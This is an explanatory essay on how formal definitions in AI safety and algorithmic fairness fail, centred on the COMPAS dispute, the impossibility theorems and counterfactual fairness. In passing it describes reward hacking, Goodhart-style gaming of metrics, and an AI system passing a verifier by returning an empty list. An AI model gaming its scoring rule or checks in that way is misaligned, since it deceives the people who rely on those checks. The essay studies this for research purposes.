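# Formal definitions in AI safety and fairness: how they spread and when their flaws were found

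## What a formal definition is and how it can fail

In research on AI safety and algorithmic fairness, a formal definition is a mathematical condition meant to capture an informal idea. "Fair" might become "the bank approves loans at the same rate in every group", and "harmless" might become "the robot leaves the room nearly as it found it". Researchers have written many such conditions for fairness, harm, low impact and corrigibility (an agent's readiness to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it). Other people then used several of them in further papers, in software and sometimes in law. Simple cases later showed that some definitions conflicted with one another, gave wrong answers or rewarded the wrong behaviour.

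*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, was an early invitation to write formal definitions in AI safety. It lists five practical problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (an AI system exploits a loophole in its own scoring rule), oversight that takes too many resources to carry out often, safe exploration during learning, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. For side effects, it suggests a penalty for "change to the environment" and notes that somebody would have to formalise that phrase. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the list with turning the philosophical worries of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky into a technical research agenda. It also observes that researchers now often treat alignment itself as a formal property to verify.

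### Why researchers want formulas

Institutions mostly rely on vague words. A social worker must act in the "best interests of the child", and an employer looks for the "most qualified applicant". According to *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019), this vagueness lets decision-makers weigh facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and lets legislators pass laws when they can't agree on the details. But it also leaves the real choice to somebody with little supervision. A formula forces its author to make that choice explicit, so others can audit and contest it. The paper's example is software that estimates the "risk" of releasing a defendant before trial. Some of these tools predict whether defendants will miss a court date, often because they lack transport, but the question at a bail hearing is whether they will flee or hurt somebody. Critics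 can point out this mismatch because the builders had to specify what the tools predict.

Machine learning also needs formulas to work. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that training means adjusting the numbers inside a model little by little to improve its score on an objective function. Someone therefore has to define a score for "be fair" before a model can be trained to improve it.

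The more ambitious reason to define something formally is to prove things about it. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes an engineer who wants to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio. The engineer makes sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one, but an adversary still recovers information from subtler statistics. In a toy version, the internal signal X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the device leaks Y = X². The correlation is zero because E[X] and E[XY] = E[X³] are both zero, but anyone who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0. If the engineer had achieved zero mutual information instead, which holds only when the two signals are statistically independent, no adversary could have learned anything from the leak. Wentworth calls a formula that holds up under this much pressure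 a "True Name", and he wants one for human values, or failing that for something like corrigibility.

### Correct theorems about the wrong condition

A proof about a formal definition shows that a system meets the condition as written, but not that the condition matches the idea it is meant to capture. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give a small example from software verification, the practice of proving that a program meets a written specification. The task is to sort a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

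Adding that requirement may still leave a gap. In *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?*, Richard Lipton (2010) starts with the repaired definition and sorts a list of people by surname, then sorts the result by first name. Alice Smith can come out ahead of Alice Jones, because the two tie on first name and the definition doesn't specify the order of ties. One reader replied that anybody who cares about ties should define "stable sorting" rather than change the definition of "sorting". That seems right, so the same condition can be adequate for one use and wrong for another.

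Verification software does not detect any of this. The *claimcheck* test set includes 182 defective examples, made from 62 textbook programs by changing either the English description or the formal contract so that the two no longer match. The verifier accepts all 182. Because these mismatches were made deliberately, they are weak evidence of how often specialists make such mistakes by accident. Mathematics offers a better measure. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems into a language that a computer can check, reviewed the translations, and then had AI models look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another 7 papers, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, mostly a trivial one. The same work reports that FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements,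 had merged 511 fixes for wrongly formalised ones by October 2026. The repository's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports that contributors who inspect proofs and disproofs from automated provers mostly find bad formalisations.

Those statements began as fairly precise mathematics. When the informal version is vague, a proof can answer a different question from the one intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes such a case. An AI proof resolved one reading of the problem, forum participants then worked out which reading was intended, and a second proof resolved that reading on 6 January 2026. "Fair" and "harmless" are vaguer than anything in Erdős's list, so their formal versions are unlikely to have a lower error rate.

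Software engineers already know about these problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites industrial studies in which a substantial fraction of the problems found during proof attempts were defects in the specification. The issue becomes more pressing when proofs are easy to produce. In *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), AI agents wrote every proof about a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and the author found that the main bottleneck was "not proof but meaning". Automatic controls could catch an unnecessary premise, but the author had to read a statement to judge whether it was the one worth proving.

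Researchers can also adopt a bad definition out of haste. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi describes how researchers, relieved to get back to mathematics after a muddy discussion, can settle on an ad hoc definition, start deriving its properties, and forget to check that it fits the concept. He admits he did this with goal-directedness. He still thinks formalisation is invaluable, and tells readers from philosophy and social science to do more of it.

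### Probability, utility and causal models

Fairness measures are calculated from counts. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans and 200 of them would default, a base rate of 20%. A score flags 250 applicants as risky, and 150 of those would default. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the score flags, 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it misses, 50 out of 200, or 25%. Among the people it flags, 60% would default. The last three rates have different denominators, and the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, was largely about which of these rates should be equal across groups.

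Definitions for agents usually start from a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. An idealised agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes o, weighted by their probabilities: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o). The agent places no value on anything the function leaves out. Suppose a robot must move a box across a room, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the short route succeeds with probability 0.95 and the long one with probability 0.94, the robot takes the short one, even if it knocks over a vase on the way.

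At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. Training favours the policy (a rule for choosing actions in each state) with the largest expected total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify which variables depend on which. Let A be 1 if Maria set her alarm, T be 1 if the trains ran, and L be 1 if she reached work on time, with L = A × T. On Monday the trains ran, but she forgot the alarm and was late. The counterfactual is what would have happened if she had set it. Computing it means keeping T at 1, changing A to 1 and recalculating L, which gives L = 1, so she would have arrived on time. During a strike, with T = 0, she would be late whether or not she set the alarm. Definitions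 of impact and harm often compare the actual outcome with a counterfactual one, called the baseline, which somebody has to choose. Amodei and colleagues considered a baseline in which a robot just stops moving, and noted that stopping may not be passive at all if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

### Five kinds of failure

Some conditions look reasonable separately but cannot all be met at once. For example, a government cannot tax everyone at the same percentage and also collect the same amount from everyone, unless all incomes are equal or the tax is zero. A proof that conditions conflict in this way is called an impossibility result, and such results typically have exceptions for special cases. Neither condition has to be wrong, but anyone who wants both has to choose between them.

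A definition can also misclassify a simple case, as when a restaurant's ban on animals excludes a guide dog. Such a case is a counterexample, though people may disagree about what it refutes. Mathematicians once defined a curve as any continuous path (x(t), y(t)), but Giuseppe Peano then found one that passes through every point of a square. Lipton counts this against the definition. The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied under Lipton's post that one could equally conclude that curves are deeper than they had seemed, and revise the intuition. Defenders of a definition of fairness or harm can likewise keep the definition and revise the intuition that conflicts with it.

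Collapse is harder to notice because nothing looks odd. If a shop offers a "loyalty discount" to every customer who has bought something before or is buying something now, everybody gets it. Lipton's mathematical version is the "special prime", a number p such that p, p + 2 and p + 4 are all prime. One of the three is always divisible by 3, so the only special prime is 3. He also tells a story, possibly a legend, of a Princeton student whose thesis proved many neat results about functions satisfying |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y|^α with α greater than 1. A visiting professor asked for an example that was not constant. None exists, because dividing both sides by |x − y| and letting y approach x shows that the slope is zero at every point. The theorems were true, but they applied only to constant functions.

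Other definitions work well as descriptions but fail when used as targets. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. It began hoarding the trash and tearing off small pieces, each of which earned a fish. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. Researchers disagree about how far the problem goes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers cannot robustly build an intended goal into an AI system, however well they specify it. Wentworth denies that every formula must break, and mutual information is a fair counterexample to the claim that they all do. But that counterexample doesn't address the concern that training may fail to instil even a perfect objective.

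The remaining kind of failure occurs when a definition relies on an assumption that does not hold in use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) examine the fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot in Florida in May 2016. The driver could override the system at any moment, a mechanism they compare to "safe interruptibility", a formal property from research on shutting agents down. The override worked, but the driver had come to rely on the automation and, according to the investigators, was not prepared to act.

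These kinds of failure overlap. Accepting the empty list is a wrong verdict, and returning it becomes gaming once training rewards an AI system for writing programs that pass the verifier.

### Levels of adoption

The damage a flaw does depends on what people have adopted from the definition, which is often only the name. *Dreams of AI alignment* quotes an old memo that blamed much simple-mindedness in AI on programmers who gave their data structures labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". *Rigor in AI* (2025) similarly complains that current terms can carry over "unproven connotations" from human life. A paper that borrows only the word "corrigible" takes on its connotations but none of the mathematics, so a counterexample to the formula barely affects the paper.

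At the next level of adoption, researchers adopt a list of desiderata, the properties that a definition or design must have, without a formula that satisfies them. Work on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that lets people switch it off, began largely with such a list. Researchers adopt the formula itself when they prove theorems about it or train systems on it, and a flaw in the formula then carries over into their results.

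Software can turn a formula into a metric that people run without reading the definition. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of outputs that fell into one of two classes, such as harmful rather than harmless. They warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

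The four-fifths rule, a legal test from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, treats a hiring procedure as suspect if one protected group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which counts as strong evidence of unlawful disparate impact. If the employer hires 41% of female applicants instead, the ratio is 0.82, which is above the threshold. The rule is a looser version of demographic parity, which requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Abebe and colleagues note that the commission intended the rule as a guideline for spotting possible discrimination, and that some practitioners now enforce it strictly while overlooking other forms of bias.

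A citation count combines all of these levels, so the history of a definition has to separate them. The question for each definition is whether people adopted it, and at what level, before anyone had deliberately tried to make it fail (a stress test), and whether such a test would have helped. Researchers can find a flaw before or after a definition is adopted. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising a robot for any distance between the current and initial states of its surroundings, and pointed out in the next sentence that such a robot would also resist changes made by people. Some flaws had been in print for decades before the definition appeared. Even an early test helps only if the people who later adopt the definition hear of the result and care about it.

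## Fairness measures for risk scores and the proofs that they conflict

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime on a scale from 1 to 10. In an investigation published on 23 May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's statistical analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), compared defendants' scores with their records over the next two years. The scores correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time.

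COMPAS's error rates differed by race. The first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) reports the rates for the data from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

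Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS and later renamed itself equivant, denied that this showed bias. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that ProPublica's error rates ignored the groups' different base rates. It preferred to measure the share of people rated high risk who went on to reoffend. That share is similar for the two groups. The error rates above, combined with base rates of 51% for black and 39% for white defendants, imply that about 62% of the black defendants rated high risk reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants rated high risk.

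According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This doesn't settle the argument, because the error distorts the company's preferred measure but has little effect on false positive and false negative rates. The base rates of 51% and 39% come from data processed the same way, so they are probably too high as well.

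### What each side wanted to be equal

The revised *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the criteria exactly. Let S be the score, and let Y be 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 otherwise. A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, so that P(Y = 1 | S = s) is equal across groups for every s. The tool flags people who score above a chosen cut-off as high risk. Predictive parity requires the share of flagged people who reoffend, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in each group. Error rate balance requires each group to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR).

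Chouldechova checked COMPAS against all three fairness measures. It was approximately calibrated by race and met predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above, but it failed error rate balance across the range of cut-offs, including the cut-off of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse. The first version of Chouldechova's paper treated predictive parity as a consequence of calibration, which the 2017 revision corrects. Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups, and each flagged person's score means either a 60% or a 90% chance of reoffending. If 80 of those flagged in the first group and 20 in the second have the lower score, 66 people in the first group and 84 in the second will reoffend. The tool is calibrated because each score means the same thing in both groups, but it lacks predictive parity because the PPVs are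 66% and 84%.

ProPublica's side of the argument soon acquired a general definition. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds, which allows a prediction Ŷ to depend on group membership A only through the true outcome Y. For yes-or-no predictions this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1,

which is error rate balance again. They also offered a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only the people with the favourable outcome. Under it, borrowers who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, and the lender may treat future defaulters in different groups differently.

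"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposed equalised odds as a replacement for demographic parity. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by lending to qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, provided it approves the same percentage of each group. When the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly those who will repay. Equalised odds always permits the perfect predictor. The paper's method for achieving it adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model. For each group, it sets the probability of approving somebody the model would accept and the probability of approving somebody it would reject. It chooses these four probabilities to equalise the error rates with the smallest expected loss, which can mean overruling some correct predictions at random.

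Hardt and colleagues published two weaknesses of their own definition, equalised odds. A bank that refuses everybody satisfies it, so they pair the condition with a loss function that penalises errors. More seriously, equalised odds uses only the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group. They proved that two situations can have the same joint statistics but differ in how the variables depend on one another, and so in what people would intuitively think fair. No test based only on these statistics can tell such situations apart, and other researchers turned to causal definitions such as counterfactual fairness.

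### How different base rates force different errors

The conflict between predictive parity and error rate balance follows from counting. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffends. The tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

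FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ.

We can use her base rates to calculate how much the false positive rates differ. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people and that the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both, so that only the base rates differ. In the group with the 51% base rate, 510 people reoffend and the tool flags 306 of them. Since these make up 60% of everyone flagged, it also flags 204 of the 490 people who do not reoffend, or 42%. In the group with the 39% base rate, it flags 234 of the 390 people who reoffend and 156 of the 610 who do not, or 26%.

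A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 26% and keep its PPV at 0.6. By the identity, its false negative rate would then rise from 40% to about 63%, so the groups would differ in false negatives instead of false positives. The only real way to equalize all three measures is with a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, and no tool for predicting crime comes near that. Such a tool would have a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, and it could miss the same share of reoffenders in each.

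The identity explains why the error rates differ, but the difference can still harm people. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence than the rest. Among people who will not reoffend, the average gap in sentence length between the groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra time a flagged defendant serves. If flagged defendants served twelve months and the rest none, ProPublica's figures would mean that the average black defendant who would not have reoffended served about 2.6 months more than the average white one. Worse criminal records do not account for the whole gap in error rates. The first version of Chouldechova's paper looked only at people charged with misdemeanours and compared defendants with similar numbers of prior offences, and considerable differences remained.

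### The theorem for scores

A tool that reports probabilities rather than a high-or-low label might seem to have more room. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score v, a share v belongs to the positive class (here, the people who reoffend).
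- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

This calibration condition is stricter than Chouldechova's, because the score has to equal the actual frequency. Under the theorem, a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets the conditions, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish between individuals.

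The proof needs little more than addition. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people who reoffend, because a set of people with score v contains a share v of reoffenders. Let x be the average score of those who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. For a group with base rate p, the average score over everybody is therefore

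(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Two groups with different base rates give different lines, which cross only at perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0. With the Broward County base rates and y = 0.6, x is 0.42 in the first equation and 0.26 in the second. These values match the false positive rates in the earlier example because both proofs multiply by the factor p/(1 − p).

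Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the groups cannot have the same average score.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result. If a method satisfies the three conditions to within a small error ε, then the data must be within f(ε) of perfect prediction or of equal base rates, where f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. A slight relaxation of the conditions therefore does not always remove the conflict. Later work studied how much relaxation a particular gap in base rates requires, which this result leaves open.

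Neither result depends on computers, so both also apply to a judge who estimates risk by instinct. The theorem does not establish which condition to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one.

### When equal error rates are the wrong target

Someone could accept the proofs and still say that fairness requires equal error rates, and that calibration must be given up. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) dispute this in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They think error rates are a poor measure of fairness even for someone willing to sacrifice everything else.

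The argument starts with a judge who has a correct estimate r of each defendant's risk of reoffending. If detaining somebody costs c and preventing a crime is worth b, detention is worthwhile when r × b is at least c, or r is at least c/b. Applying this one threshold to everyone treats equally risky people alike. Suppose the threshold is 25% and every defendant has a risk of either 10% or 50%. Group A has 50 people at each level, and group B has 80 at the lower level and 20 at the higher. The judge detains everyone at 50%. Although the judge applies the same rule to both groups, the false positive rate is 36% in group A, where 25 of the 70 people who would not have reoffended are jailed, and 12% in group B, where 10 of 82 are.

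Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether a judge holds two groups to the same standard depends on decisions at the margin, about people close to the threshold. The false positive rate also includes people far from the threshold, so it depends partly on how risk is distributed in each group. A change in that distribution can change the rate even when every decision stays the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences mainly among black people, and that judges release these low-risk defendants. If this adds 50 people at 10% risk to group A, the group's false positive rate falls from 36% to 22%, even though the group is worse off.

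They then estimated what would be lost by equalising false positive rates in Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white ones were rearrested for violent offences. They supposed that the right threshold was 25%, which amounts to detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. The best way to equalise the rates was then to use a threshold of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. Their text assigns the 17% threshold to black defendants, but this must be a mistake, because black defendants have the higher false positive rate under a common threshold. Equalising the rates therefore means detaining fewer of them, which requires the higher threshold. The paper then also describes the white threshold as too strict and the black one as too lenient.

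They argue that both groups lose. White defendants go to jail at risk levels that do not justify it, and black communities bear more violent crime, because most victims know their attacker. But black defendants who go free under the higher threshold benefit, so black people as a group lose overall only if one accepts the 25% figure as the right balance between detention and crime.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also tested Hardt and colleagues' suggestion that equalised odds gives developers a reason to collect better data on groups that the model predicts badly. In Broward County, predictions were about equally good for both races. The probability that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by merging high-risk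 and low-risk people and giving them their average score. The false positive rates became equal when the probability for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so a developer could meet the criterion by discarding information.

Calibrated scores can also be unfair. A bank that wants to refuse black applicants, who live mostly in postcodes with high default rates, could score applicants by postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy black applicants. The weaker definition of calibration requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group, so even a score that ranks everybody in reverse order can satisfy it. A tool can also be calibrated for one characteristic but not another.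 In Broward County, less than half of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score.

The single-threshold rule also has a weakness, because nobody observes true risk. Courts record arrests, and police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this and suggest predicting violent offences, where they expect less distortion. They also concede that a single threshold may be wrong if detention harms one group more than another.

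*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) quantifies the inframarginality objection as the share of people for whom a classifier's decision differs from the one a single threshold on true risk would produce. In simulations and on two standard datasets about income and medical expenses, putting more weight on group criteria in training often raised this share. True risk was unknown for the real datasets, so Biswas and colleagues used estimates from a model with all the available features. They note that the measure needs objectively recorded outcomes from a representative sample, and that bail data don't meet the second requirement because courts see reoffending only among the people they release. The criterion that best answers the inframarginality objection is therefore hard to check for bail decisions, which prompted the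 dispute.

### Attempts to live with the conflict

Several researchers accept the proofs but doubt that they matter as much as people think. For example, *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) requires calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions based on them, with the same cut-off for everybody.

An example with the Broward County base rates shows how calibrated scores can produce decisions with equal error rates. Suppose a tool flags people with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. About 68% of the black defendants and 56% of the white defendants it flags reoffend, compared with about 37% and 27% of those it does not flag. If each person's score is the percentage for their race and flag, the scores are calibrated, because each equals the actual frequency of reoffending. A cut-off of 54%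 separates the flagged from the unflagged in both groups, so the decisions have equal error rates. A cut-off of 60% would not work, because flagged white defendants would fall below it. Reich and Vijaykumar derive the general condition that, in each group, flagged people must reoffend at a rate no lower than the cut-off and unflagged people at a rate below it.

Their own algorithm looks for the most accurate scores of this kind, and on the COMPAS data it removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This is consistent with the theorems, because predictive parity fails (68% against 56%) and the average scores of non-reoffenders still differ by race. The method also has to reassign some people's scores at random. This looks uncomfortably close to the blurring of scores that Corbett-Davies and Goel warn about, although the aim here is to equalise errors while losing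 as little accuracy as possible.

In a lending example, Reich and Vijaykumar aimed only to give creditworthy people with more and with less education the same chance of approval. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of the creditworthy people with more education and 66.1% of those with less. The adjusted model approved 72.7% of each group, and the lender's loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. Leaving out sensitive data, a common alternative, lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised the loss to 0.591.

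The other approach is to require only approximate equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners would often accept a difference of a few percentage points. They tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute, drawn from five real datasets on school examinations in Ukraine, pupils in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and census-type records from the United States. For each combination, they checked whether some selection of people would keep the differences between groups in FPR, FNR and PPV within a small margin. In all but 3 of the 32, such a selection existed for at least one number of people selected.

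Whether a solution existed depended on the base rates themselves as well as the gap between them. In one task, racial groups' base rates differed by 20.6 percentage points, and solutions existed for selection rates from 5% to 55%. In another, rural and urban pupils' results in a German examination differed by 18.4 points, and there was no solution. The base rates were near 50% in the first task, and were 27% and 9% in the second. This fits the identity, because the ratio between the two groups' values of p/(1 − p) is much larger in the second task.

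With a tolerance of five points, COMPAS could meet all three measures despite the 12-point gap in base rates between black and white defendants. If the PPV were 64% for black defendants and 59% for white ones, and the false negative rates were 50% and 45%, the identity would give false positive rates of about 29% and 24%. The figures for white defendants are close to those COMPAS already had. For black defendants, the false positive rate would fall from 45% to 29%, but the tool would miss 50% of reoffenders instead of 28%.

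The experiment by Bell and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their paper's title. They searched for acceptable selections using the known outcomes, which lenders and judges don't have when they make their decisions. An acceptable selection may exist even if no model could find it from the information available beforehand, and they leave open how to find one. Their result does not contradict the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which shows only that the margin cannot shrink to zero while the base rates remain different and prediction remains imperfect.

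Base rates can change. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) points out that most fairness research treats people's traits as fixed, while economists often treat a trait such as skill as something people invest in. If an employer's rule affects whether members of a group think training is worthwhile, the rule helps produce the base rate that later seems to justify it. Evaluating a fairness criterion on past data would not reveal this.

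In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) propose keeping the conflicting measures and no longer treating the conflict as a defect. They give three reasons. First, different groups of people mean different things by fairness, so dropping a measure leaves out some group's view. Second, a concept like fairness has no single defining property, so several measures capture more of it than one. Third, training a model on several conflicting goals may stop it from exploiting the quirks of any one of them. They recommend that developers set explicit tolerance bands and record whose values each measure represents.

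The first reason seems right for reporting, since an audit that publishes every rate lets readers apply their own standard. The third has weaker support, because much of the evidence comes from other kinds of machine learning, such as training one model both to label objects in images and to judge their distance. Someone still has to set the tolerance bands, and setting a wide band for one kind of error is a decision about who bears those errors. A court that must choose a cut-off cannot leave that choice to a list of measures.

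### What researchers knew in 2016, and in 1971

A proof of the conflict was available before anyone could have adopted equalised odds from the paper that introduced it. ProPublica published in May 2016, and Kleinberg and colleagues released their proof in September. The equalised odds paper is dated 11 October 2016 and already cites that proof as concurrent work. Chouldechova's first version appeared the same month. Northpointe's analysts had also observed, in their reply to ProPublica, that error rates are hard to equalise when base rates differ.

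As Hardt and colleagues note, Dwork and colleagues had pointed out many of the flaws of demographic parity in 2012, yet new methods for achieving it continued to appear in 2013 and 2015. Calibration had been in use even longer. Chouldechova traces it to educational and psychological testing, where it was an accepted standard long before anyone applied it to COMPAS.

Researchers in that field had also encountered the conflict. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington expressed several definitions of a culturally fair test as conditions on correlations. Let r(C,X) be the correlation between cultural group and test score, r(C,Y) the correlation between group and later performance, and r(X,Y) the correlation between score and performance. One definition requires that group add nothing to the prediction of performance once the score is known, which gives r(C,Y) = r(C,X) × r(X,Y). Another requires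 that group add nothing to the prediction of the score once performance is known, which gives r(C,X) = r(C,Y) × r(X,Y). The first definition is related to calibration and the second to equalised odds.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives r(C,Y) = r(C,Y) × r(X,Y)². This holds only if r(C,Y) is zero, which means the groups perform equally well on average, or if r(X,Y) is 1 or −1, which means the test predicts perfectly. These conditions correspond, in terms of correlations, to the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell drew the parallels between the two literatures in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019), more than two years after the COMPAS dispute began.

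## Causal definitions of fairness and the dispute over what they imply

Hardt and colleagues had proved that two situations can have identical statistics on predictions, outcomes and groups even when people would judge them differently. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed adding a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of the data. In one example, a city predicts crime from arrest records. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, and segregated housing has concentrated one racial group there, so that group has more arrests even if everybody breaks the law equally often. Equal opportunity cannot correct this, because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes, and here the records are biased. Leaving race out of the data doesn't help much either, because race can often be inferred from neighbourhood.

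Under their definition, counterfactual fairness, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, such as race, and X the other observed facts. Let U be background factors that none of the observed variables cause, and Ŷ the prediction. Then Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for all values of x, a, a′ and y,

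P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←a′ means setting A to a′ in the model and recalculating whatever depends on it. Both sides concern the same person, with the same evidence x and a. To compute the right-hand side, an analyst infers U from that evidence, sets A to a′, and recalculates X and the prediction.

### The red car

An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anybody else and have no more accidents. If U is aggressiveness, X is the preference for red cars and Y is the accident rate, a linear version is

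X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

Suppose α = β = 1 and γ = 2, half of all drivers belong to the group (A = 1), and U has a variance of 1. An insurer that fits a straight line to predict Y from X, without using race, gets a slope of 1.6. A driver in the group with U = 1 has X = 2. If the same driver were not in the group, X would be 1 and the prediction would be 1.6 lower, so the price still depends on race.

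If the insurer uses race as well, the best fit is Ŷ = 2X − 2A, which equals 2U. For this driver, it gives 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 in the actual world and 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 in the counterfactual one. In this model, the insurer has to use race to cancel its effect.

Adding race to the regression doesn't always work. In the policing example, where the neighbourhood itself raises arrests, a regression on neighbourhood and race is not counterfactually fair. The general method is to predict only from variables that A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues tried this on data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores. They distinguished three levels of assumption. Level 1 uses only observed variables that race and sex don't affect, but they thought the data contained none. Level 2 postulates a hidden "knowledge" variable and infers it from the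 grades and scores. Level 3 subtracts from each grade or score the part that race and sex predict, and uses the remainder. The typical prediction error was 0.929 at Level 2 and 0.918 at Level 3, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the observed variables.

The loss of accuracy from counterfactual fairness may be smaller than it looks, because the data used to measure accuracy is also biased. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) proved that when group and outcome are linked only through how people were selected into the data, the best counterfactually fair predictor can also be the most accurate one for the unselected population.

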